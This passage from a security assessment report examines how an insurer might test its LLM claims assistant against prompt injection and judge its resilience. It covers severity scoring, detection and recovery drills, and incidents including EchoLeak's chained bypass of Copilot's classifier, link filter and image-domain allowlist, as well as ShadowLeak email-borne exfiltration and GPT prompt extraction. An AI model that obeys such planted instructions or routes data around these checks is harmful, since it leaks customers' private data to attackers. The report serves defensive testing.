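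| Attack requirements | Present | The attack works only sometimes, and the attacker can't control when |
| Privileges required | Low | The testers used the mailbox of a customer with an open claim |
| User interaction | None | Nobody else has to do anything |
| Harm to the application | Low for confidentiality, none otherwise | Each success reveals limited data from one claim |
| Harm to other systems | None | The leak doesn't damage or open another system |

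The base score is 2.3 (low). An assessor could instead set attack requirements to "none", on the grounds that a thief can keep sending emails. That change alone raises the score to 5.3 (medium).

For AIVSS, the assistant gets 1 for autonomy because replies go out without human approval, 1 for natural-language control, and 1 for unpredictability because the filter is off. Tools, context and opacity get 0.5 each because the tools are limited, the model uses only a few kinds of information, and the traces don't show why it made its choices. The other four factors played no part in the leak, so they get 0. The sum is 4.5. The testers have a working demonstration and there is no effective mitigation, so *T* is 0.97 and *M* is 1.

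| Attack requirements | CVSS-B | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 2.3 (low) | 5.7 (medium) |
| None | 5.3 (medium) | 7.4 (high) |

AIVSS rates the finding one band higher in both rows. The disagreement about attack requirements affects AIVSS too, so one debatable choice still moves the result by a band. Neither calculation includes the success rate. AIVSS even raises the score for unpredictability, although unpredictability is why most of the thief's emails fail.

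The scoring also handles repairs oddly. If the developers fix the search code so that it never returns another customer's claim, this leak becomes impossible, but the strongest mitigation value lowers the score by only a third, to 3.8 in the first row and 4.9 in the second. OWASP justifies the limit by arguing that no mitigation removes all the risk from an agent's unpredictable behaviour, and calls the number provisional. When code can remove a flaw entirely, the insurer should retest and close the finding instead of lowering its score.

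### Severity and operational risk

Pinacho-Davidson separates the severity of a problem from its operational risk. Severity concerns the model's general behaviour, such as how easily someone can manipulate it, and testers can assess it before they know how the model will be used. Operational risk arises when real users work with the model in a particular business process that involves sensitive information. A model that follows instructions in attachments has the same weakness in a recipe app and in the insurer's claims assistant, but only the claims assistant can reveal another customer's claim.

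The proposal builds on a scoring method from *A Proposal for Evaluating the Operational Risk for ChatBots* (Pinacho-Davidson, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025). The method gives separate scores from 0 to 10 for harm to the organisation, to users and to third parties. The scanner Garak sends test prompts and records how often the chatbot fails. The method multiplies this failure rate by a weight for the effort needed to cause the failure, then by a weight for the industry or the users' age. The effort weight is 1.1 if the chatbot fails unprovoked, 0.77 if the user simply asks for the bad behaviour and 0.44 if the user needs an advanced technique such as prompt injection.

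The industry weights provide only rough context. They combine the average cost of data breaches with the amount of AI policy in each sector, and they rate finance and insurance as "low" impact. A phone insurer and a health insurer would get the same weight. The researchers tried the method on a university chatbot with three small, now outdated models. These wrote scam messages in 62% to 99% of tests, yet their scores for harm to third parties were only 2.5 to 3.0. The printed formula also appears to contain a mistake, because it takes the lower of two risks where the text specifies the higher one. With the formula as printed, a chatbot that constantly leaked data but never crashed would score zero for harm to the organisation.

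The low weight for prompt injection reflects a claim, which Pinacho-Davidson repeats in the later paper, that behaviour needing deliberate manipulation is "comparatively less severe". One argument for this is that an unprovoked failure can affect any user, while a manipulated one requires someone with skill and a motive. Another is that a user who tricks a chatbot shares responsibility for the result. Both arguments work well for a user who spends an hour getting a chatbot to insult them.

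They work badly for the claims assistant, where the person who sends the attachment is not the person whose data leaks. The leak harms the victim just as much when an attacker shares the blame. The need for skill and motive also offers little protection when an automated tool can write the attack and a false claim can earn 500 euros.

Testers could compare the risks better by multiplying the number of relevant emails by the failure rate and then considering the harm from each failure. If the insurer receives 20,000 ordinary emails a year and one in 10,000 causes an accidental leak, there will be two leaks a year, probably to people with no use for the data. If thieves send 1,000 malicious emails with a 1.5% success rate, they get 15 leaks of claims they chose. Under the weights of 0.44 and 1.1, those 15 leaks would count as only six accidental ones. Giving attacks less weight might be reasonable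 for an internal tool that only a few trusted employees can reach. Testers could make this adjustment in Pinacho-Davidson's later framework by adding knowledge of the deployment, but the framework is a proposal without an experiment and gives no rule for the adjustment.

### Findings that needed inside knowledge

Under CVSS, the testers' access to the insurer's documents is no reason to mark a finding down. FIRST tells assessors to assume that the attacker has advanced knowledge of the target, including its general configuration and default defences. However, if the attack needs a secret that reconnaissance would not reveal, such as an encryption key, assessors should rate its complexity as high.

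OWASP doesn't follow this consistently. In one AIVSS example, a message passes through a customer-facing agent and makes the agents behind it fail. The assessor rates attack complexity as high because writing such a message "requires knowledge of internal logic". Under FIRST's rule, that knowledge shouldn't affect the rating unless it amounts to a secret.

FIRST's approach has a practical advantage. If the insurer lowered a score because outsiders didn't know about a tool, it would have to raise the score as soon as a former employee mentioned the tool online, even though the software hadn't changed. The lower score would also be wrong from the start for an attacker who already works at the insurer.

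Still, the insurer can't repair everything at once, so it is reasonable to ask how soon an outsider could find each flaw. For the leak, the testers learned from the tool description that the assistant can look up claims by number. A customer could guess this from ordinary replies, and the numbers are consecutive, so the documents probably saved the testers only a few hours. An outsider would take much longer to find an attack that depends on knowing the alert threshold.

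The testers' notes from their first day without documents are the best evidence for these estimates. The insurer can record each estimate beside the severity score and, within a severity band, fix first the findings an outsider could discover soonest.

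## Whether a passed assessment shows resilience

Resilience is the ability to prevent attacks, limit the damage of those that succeed, detect them and recover. An assessment can produce evidence for all four, but each needs a different kind of test. If the insurer repairs every finding and the claims assistant passes the retest, the result is evidence only for the abilities that were tested.

| Part | Evidence from the assessment | What remains open |
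|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Attacks fail, and the traces show which control stopped them | Attacks nobody tried, and successes too rare to show up in the number of attempts |
| Limit | Testers start as if an injection had worked and measure how many claims and how much money they can reach | Damage through a route that the scenario left out |
| Detect | The time from the first hostile email to an alert, to a person reading it and to a blocked mailbox | Whether a different attack on a different day would take as long to notice |
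| Recover | Developers restore the application after a planted change, and the testers check the result | Harm that nobody can undo, such as an email that has already gone out |

The number of claims a thief can open depends on both the software's limits and how quickly the security team responds. A thief who can open 20 claims an hour gets 120 if the team takes six hours to block the mailbox. If the software lets each sender open only five claims a day, a thief with one mailbox gets at most five a day, even if the team is slow.

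The insurer also has to define "time to detection". Suppose the testers send the first hostile email at 9:00. The software raises an alert at 14:00, and someone reads it at 16:30 and blocks the mailbox at 17:00. Detection took five hours if measured to the alert and seven and a half if measured to when a person read it, while the testers had access for eight. If nobody notices anything during a two-week exercise, the result is "not detected within 14 days". Leaving such cases out of an average would make the monitoring look faster than it is.

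Some attacks leave little for the victim's staff to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the feature search a connected Gmail inbox and send private data to an attacker's web address. The request came from OpenAI's service, so it might not have appeared in the logs of the user's browser or the employer's computers. The claims assistant's tools run in the insurer's software, which can log every call, but the insurer can't see inside the model host's systems.

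To test recovery, the testers can plant a hostile sentence in the saved memory of the test copy, process invented claims for ten days and then tell the developers that something is wrong. A successful rollback has to pass three checks:

- The sentence is gone from the memory, the search index and any backup the insurer might restore later.
- The legitimate claims from those ten days are still there.
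- The assistant handles a standard set of emails as it did before the attack.

Restoring last night's backup would fail the first check because that backup also contains the sentence, so the developers have to find out when the sentence was added before restoring. If the suspected cause is the hosted model, the insurer may be unable to roll back, since the provider may have withdrawn the earlier version. Recovery then means that clerks can process claims without the assistant until someone finds a solution, and the insurer can rehearse this too.

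### The argument from a pass to resilience

Even with good results for all four parts, the manager's announcement depends on an argument with five premises:

1. The documents describe the deployed system.
2. The tested scenarios cover the attacks that matter.
3. The testers were at least as able as likely attackers.
4. The test copy behaves like production.
5. The system has not changed since the test.

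A pass here means that the control was present, the attack reached it and the control stopped it.

### Do the documents describe the system?

The reviewer compares the documents with the live application only where the insurer has access, and only on the day of the check. The assessment can completely miss a component that appears in neither the documents nor the network records. The model's host may also run filters or keep logs that the insurer knows about only from the contract.

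The insurer can partly answer this by making a narrower claim, such as "The prompt, tool permissions and data flows matched the documents on 12 November". The reviewer has evidence for that claim, and the report can list the host's internal systems as unverified.

Pinacho-Davidson proposes a more ambitious solution, in which the application produces a digitally signed record with every relevant response. The record would list the context, the retrieved sources, the components involved and the main decisions. An auditor could then compare the documents with what the application did in thousands of cases. The signature would reveal later tampering, but it couldn't show that the record was complete when the software signed it. If the developers forgot to include the error-tracking service, every record would omit it and still have a valid signature.

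This premise matters less than it seems to, because the testers attack the application itself. An error in the diagram may waste a day of testing without hiding a flaw. An omission does more harm if it leads the testers to skip part of the application.

### Do the scenarios cover the attacks that matter?

Nobody can list every sentence that might manipulate a model. Testers pick scenarios from what they already know, and automated services miss many attacks even within a fixed set of scenarios.

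A retest can make the coverage look better than it is. Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, attacked popular GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that people publish in OpenAI's store. They then rebuilt some of the GPTs with defensive instructions in the prompt and repeated the attacks. The defence worked, but the researchers had written it with those attacks in mind, so the result is weak evidence that the instructions would stop other attacks.

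EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a good test of this premise because Copilot had several safeguards against this kind of attack. The security firm Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain that an outsider could use a single email to get confidential data out of a company, without the victim clicking on anything. The attack got past four safeguards or limits in turn:

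- A classifier that looks for injections accepted the email because it resembled ordinary business correspondence.
- A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed one link format.
- Stealing data through a link would normally require a click, but the chat window loaded images automatically, and an image's address could carry the data.
- The window loaded images only from approved domains, but an approved Microsoft service would pass the request on to an outside address.

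Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and reported no known attacks on customers.

Each safeguard might well have passed a test against the attack its designers expected. The general type of attack was also already known. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a researcher had reported a Copilot flaw in February 2024 in which a phishing email made the assistant collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link. The attack required the user to click the link, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. A test scenario that repeated this attack exactly would have missed EchoLeak, but one with the broader goal of sending inbox data to an outside server might have found it.

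In hindsight, document review and attacks could each have exposed part of EchoLeak. A reviewer could have checked whether any of the approved domains forwarded requests to other addresses. Reddy and Gujral match this step to existing controls in NIST's catalogue, including the one on enforcing information flows, so a requirement to check already existed. Finding the link format that the filter missed would probably have taken an attack, because a reviewer reading a description of the filter would have learned only that it removes outside links.

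The best way to address the coverage problem is to report which effects the system prevents instead of which wordings it blocks. If the claims assistant's search code refuses to return any claim the sender isn't allowed to see, that result also applies to future emails, whatever their wording. For protections that depend on the model, the insurer should name the scenarios it tested and assert nothing about others.

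### Were the testers as able as the attackers?

Competent reviewers can still miss a flaw that an attacker finds. In a case from August 2026, the Canadian company Coinkite had used AI tools to review the firmware of Coldcard, its bitcoin storage device. The tools missed a critical flaw in how software components interacted, and attackers stole over $100 million, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Review Fails to Detect Vulnerability, Enabling $100 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026), a short, AI-generated incident summary.

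Coldcard isn't an LLM application, but its failure despite a review is relevant to the reviewers' ability and, because the flaw lay between components, to the review's coverage. Either a document review that traced data between components or an attack on the assembled device might have found the flaw. The summary gives too little detail to tell which would have worked better. The insurer can at least avoid relying on a single kind of reviewer, since people and different AI tools may miss different flaws.

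The attackers who stole from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 were much more patient than most tests allow for. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's account. In June, an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's passwords, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on its wallets. In September, they posed as recruiters from an invented company, interviewed another engineer and gave them a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to reach two more engineers' systems. It isn't clear whether this involved prompt injection.

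Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that the attackers next found a credential that let them run their own software inside Binance's network. On 29 October they used this to reach the service that signs transactions, and they took 233 million units of the currency XRP between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC.

Few testers are allowed to set up a fake company or deceive job applicants for months, so the case is mainly relevant to the premise about ability. It is also relevant to coverage, because a test plan that considered only outsiders would have omitted an AI tool that employees use. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, head of a security company, argues that the victim's AI tool was the only new element. Segal also lists an overly broad deployment permission among the causes.

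A document review could have found that permission, and a simulated attack from an engineer's computer could have shown how far the AI tool reached. The control team can give testers that computer as a leg-up, so they don't need to invent a company. However, Binance's findings are still preliminary, and outside experts have yet to review them.

The theft also shows why prevention alone is a poor measure of resilience. Binance noticed the abnormal transfers and suspended withdrawals, but the attackers had created authorisations that bypassed the normal withdrawal system, and Binance had to work out how to revoke them while the attack was under way. The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56, almost four hours after the first, and Binance finished revoking one wallet's authorisation at 00:10. It reported that about $2.85 billion had been frozen or intercepted. A recovery exercise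 might have revealed beforehand that nobody had a quick way to cancel such authorisations. Even an alarm after ten minutes would have been too late for the XRP, so an hourly limit on outgoing transfers might have helped more.

Segal adds that detection also faces a non-technical obstacle, because an employee who suspects that a job interview was fake can't report it without admitting to looking for another job. Segal suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone for such a report. A tester could check whether staff know about that promise.

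The report on the claims assistant should answer doubts about the testers by stating which attacker they imitated. "A customer with ten emails and no inside help did not obtain another customer's data" is a much narrower claim than "attackers cannot obtain customer data". The documents give testers information that outsiders can often get for themselves. Wu, Wu and Zheng extracted the instructions of popular GPTs with an overall success rate of more than 80%, and the contents of custom tools and knowledge files with a success rate of 100%. But the documents can't make up for a lack of skill or imagination, so the report should also describe the testers' experience and tools.

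### Does the copy behave like production?

The insurer can list the known differences, such as the missing clerk and the empty memory, but the dangerous ones are more likely to be those nobody thought to list.

Testers could easily miss EchoLeak in an incomplete copy of Copilot, because the attack's last two steps took place in the chat window and in another Microsoft service. If the copy returned Copilot's answers as plain text, they would see an odd web address but no leak. There is no evidence that Microsoft tested Copilot this way, but the insurer could make this mistake. If its test mailbox displays replies as plain text while customers' mail programs load images, its testers will miss any leak that happens when a customer opens the reply.

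Other differences develop over time. After a year in production, the saved memory contains notes from thousands of conversations, and some of the notes contradict each other. The developers may also have raised a limit during a busy week and never lowered it.

The testers can look for unknown differences between the copy and production by sending the same 100 harmless emails through both, using invented customers. They then compare how often the model calls each tool, which records the search returns and how long each step takes. The replies will differ anyway, but if production searches the policy handbook for 90 of the emails and the copy searches it for only 40, something important probably differs. The testers should find the cause before they rely on results from the copy.

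This comparison covers only normal use, so the two systems might still respond differently to an attack. Confirming a few attacks in production reduces this doubt further. For the other attacks, testers can claim only that the copy resisted them and that the known differences gave no reason to expect production to behave otherwise.

### Has the system changed since the test?

This premise is the most certain of the five to become false. Developers edit prompts, add tools and give new people access, and a report from November doesn't cover later changes. The reported breach of Lilli, the AI platform the consulting firm McKinsey built for its staff, may be an example.

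CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* is a security company's account of what its AI agent found on 28 February 2026 in Lilli, McKinsey's AI platform. Lilli's technical documentation was public and listed more than 200 endpoints, the addresses through which programs use a service. Of these, 22 required no login, including one that saved users' searches to a database. The developers had handled the search values safely but inserted the field names directly into the database command, which made SQL injection possible. CodeWall says its agent could read and change the whole production database within two hours, and that neither McKinsey's scanners nor a standard tool had found the flaw.

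*CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a critical commentary, considers the flaw credible and notes that McKinsey acknowledged the problems and fixed them within hours. But McKinsey's investigation found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorized party had accessed client data or confidential information. CodeWall's figure of 46.5 million chat messages may therefore describe what the agent could have reached rather than what it read or copied. CodeWall also sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in a dramatic story.

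The evidence that a change after testing exposed Lilli is weaker. In an anonymous comment on Hacker News' *How we hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, someone who claims inside knowledge wrote that Lilli was once available only on the company's internal network, and that McKinsey requires an outside penetration test before launching such a tool even to a small group. If both statements are true, Lilli may have passed a test when only employees could reach the endpoint and a missing login would have been a much smaller problem. Nobody has confirmed the comment. The confirmed facts fit the coverage premise better, because the scanners tested for SQL injection and missed an unusual form of it.

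A document review could have found the 22 open endpoints by checking the endpoint list against a rule that every endpoint needs a login. The injection through field names would have been easier to find by attacking the application or reading its code closely. Either discovery would have helped, because requiring a login would have kept strangers away from the faulty endpoint even before anyone repaired it.

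Lilli's system prompts were in the same database. According to CodeWall, an attacker could have rewritten them without changing the code or releasing a new version. A company that repeats its tests only after a release would miss such a change. CodeWall's claim that the change would leave no trace in the logs is too strong, as the commentary points out, because that depends on what the database records. The insurer can detect such changes by having a separate program compare the live prompt with the approved version every few minutes. The approved version must be stored where the application can't write to it.

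### Changes by the model's provider

The insurer controls its own releases, but the hosted model can change without the insurer doing anything. Pinacho-Davidson argues that a one-off audit is insufficient because models are updated, new information sources are added and rules change, so applications need continuous oversight. This is an argument, not an experimental result, but the QueryIPI experiments lend some support to the concern. Attacks fitted to one model succeeded far less often on three others with the same system prompts. Those models came from different companies, so an update to a single model may well have a smaller effect, and it could make attacks either more or less likely to succeed.

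Microsoft fixed EchoLeak by changing Copilot in May 2025. Customers had to do nothing, and the public advisory followed on 11 June. A customer who had tested Copilot in April would have had a different product by the end of May, probably without knowing it. That change was helpful, but an update delivered the same way can also make the product more likely to follow hostile instructions.

The insurer can ask its provider for a fixed model version and for notice before that version is retired. If the contract allows neither, the insurer has to look for changes in the model's behaviour, for example by running the same 50 of the testers' emails through the test copy every week. Leaks would be too rare to count, so the insurer should measure an earlier step, such as how often the model requests another customer's claim. The repaired search code now blocks these requests, but they still appear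 in the traces.

Suppose the model normally makes such a request for 20% of the emails, or about ten out of 50. If the attempts are independent and the insurer investigates whenever the count reaches 16, it will have a false alarm in about 3% of weeks, or once or twice a year. If an update doubles the rate to 40%, one weekly run will catch it about 90% of the time. An increase to 30% has only a 43% chance of triggering an alarm in any one week. A new model may also resist the 50 saved emails but be easier to fool with others, so someone has to replace some of the emails regularly.

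### Attackers' growing use of AI

An application can become easier to attack even if nobody changes it. OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* (2026), another AI-generated summary, reports that attackers took $4.7 million from Secret Network, a blockchain project, in July 2026 by exploiting old code with the help of AI tools. The premise about the testers' ability therefore also goes out of date, since testers who matched the likely attackers in January may be well behind them by December.

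Attacks may also be getting cheaper. CodeWall's founder told The Stack that breaching Lilli took $20 of model use. That figure comes from the seller of the tool and doesn't include the cost of building it. Still, if it is even roughly right, an insurer can no longer assume that a petty fraudster will use only copied attacks. The attacker profile for the claims assistant listed the fraudster as having "little skill" and sending a few emails, and the insurer should review both entries at least once a year.

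AI isn't behind every large attack. Segal says that none of the attackers' other steps at Binance required a model, and that a fake recruiter would have been possible 20 years ago. Spending the whole test budget on AI-driven attacks would be a mistake while someone with an old credential can still start software on the production network.

The insurer can try similar tools on its own application first. Running a current attack agent against the test copy every few months costs little compared with a new assessment, and would give some warning when attacks that used to need an expert no longer do.

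### When to test again

A full assessment after every change would cost too much, and one every three years would leave most changes untested. The insurer can instead decide in advance which changes trigger which tests:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or settings | The saved emails, several times each, and the scenarios that depend on the model's behaviour |
| Edited system prompt or tool description | The comparison with the insurer's policies, and the attacks on the affected tools |
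| New connector, or new permission for an existing one | The data-flow review, the permission checks and new attack scenarios |
| New users, or access from the public internet | The login check for every endpoint, and the attacker profiles |
| Newly published type of attack | A search for the same route in the claims assistant, then an attack if the route exists |
| Repair of a serious flaw | The old attack, new wordings and a direct test of the repaired control |

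These triggers work only if someone hears about the change. If a developer connects a shared calendar without telling anyone, no retest will take place. The insurer therefore also needs continuous monitoring, which can compare the live prompt, tool permissions and network connections with the approved list and report any difference.

Operators can monitor for attacks as well as changes. Refused payment proposals and requests for other people's claims are good signs of an attack, because honest customers should rarely cause either. But a month without alerts could mean either that nobody attacked the application or that the alerts stopped working.

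To tell the difference, the insurer can send one hostile test email each month, using an invented customer, without telling the security team when. It then measures how long after the email arrives someone blocks the mailbox. If this took two hours in January and four days in March, detection has probably got worse, and the insurer can look for the cause before a real thief benefits from it.
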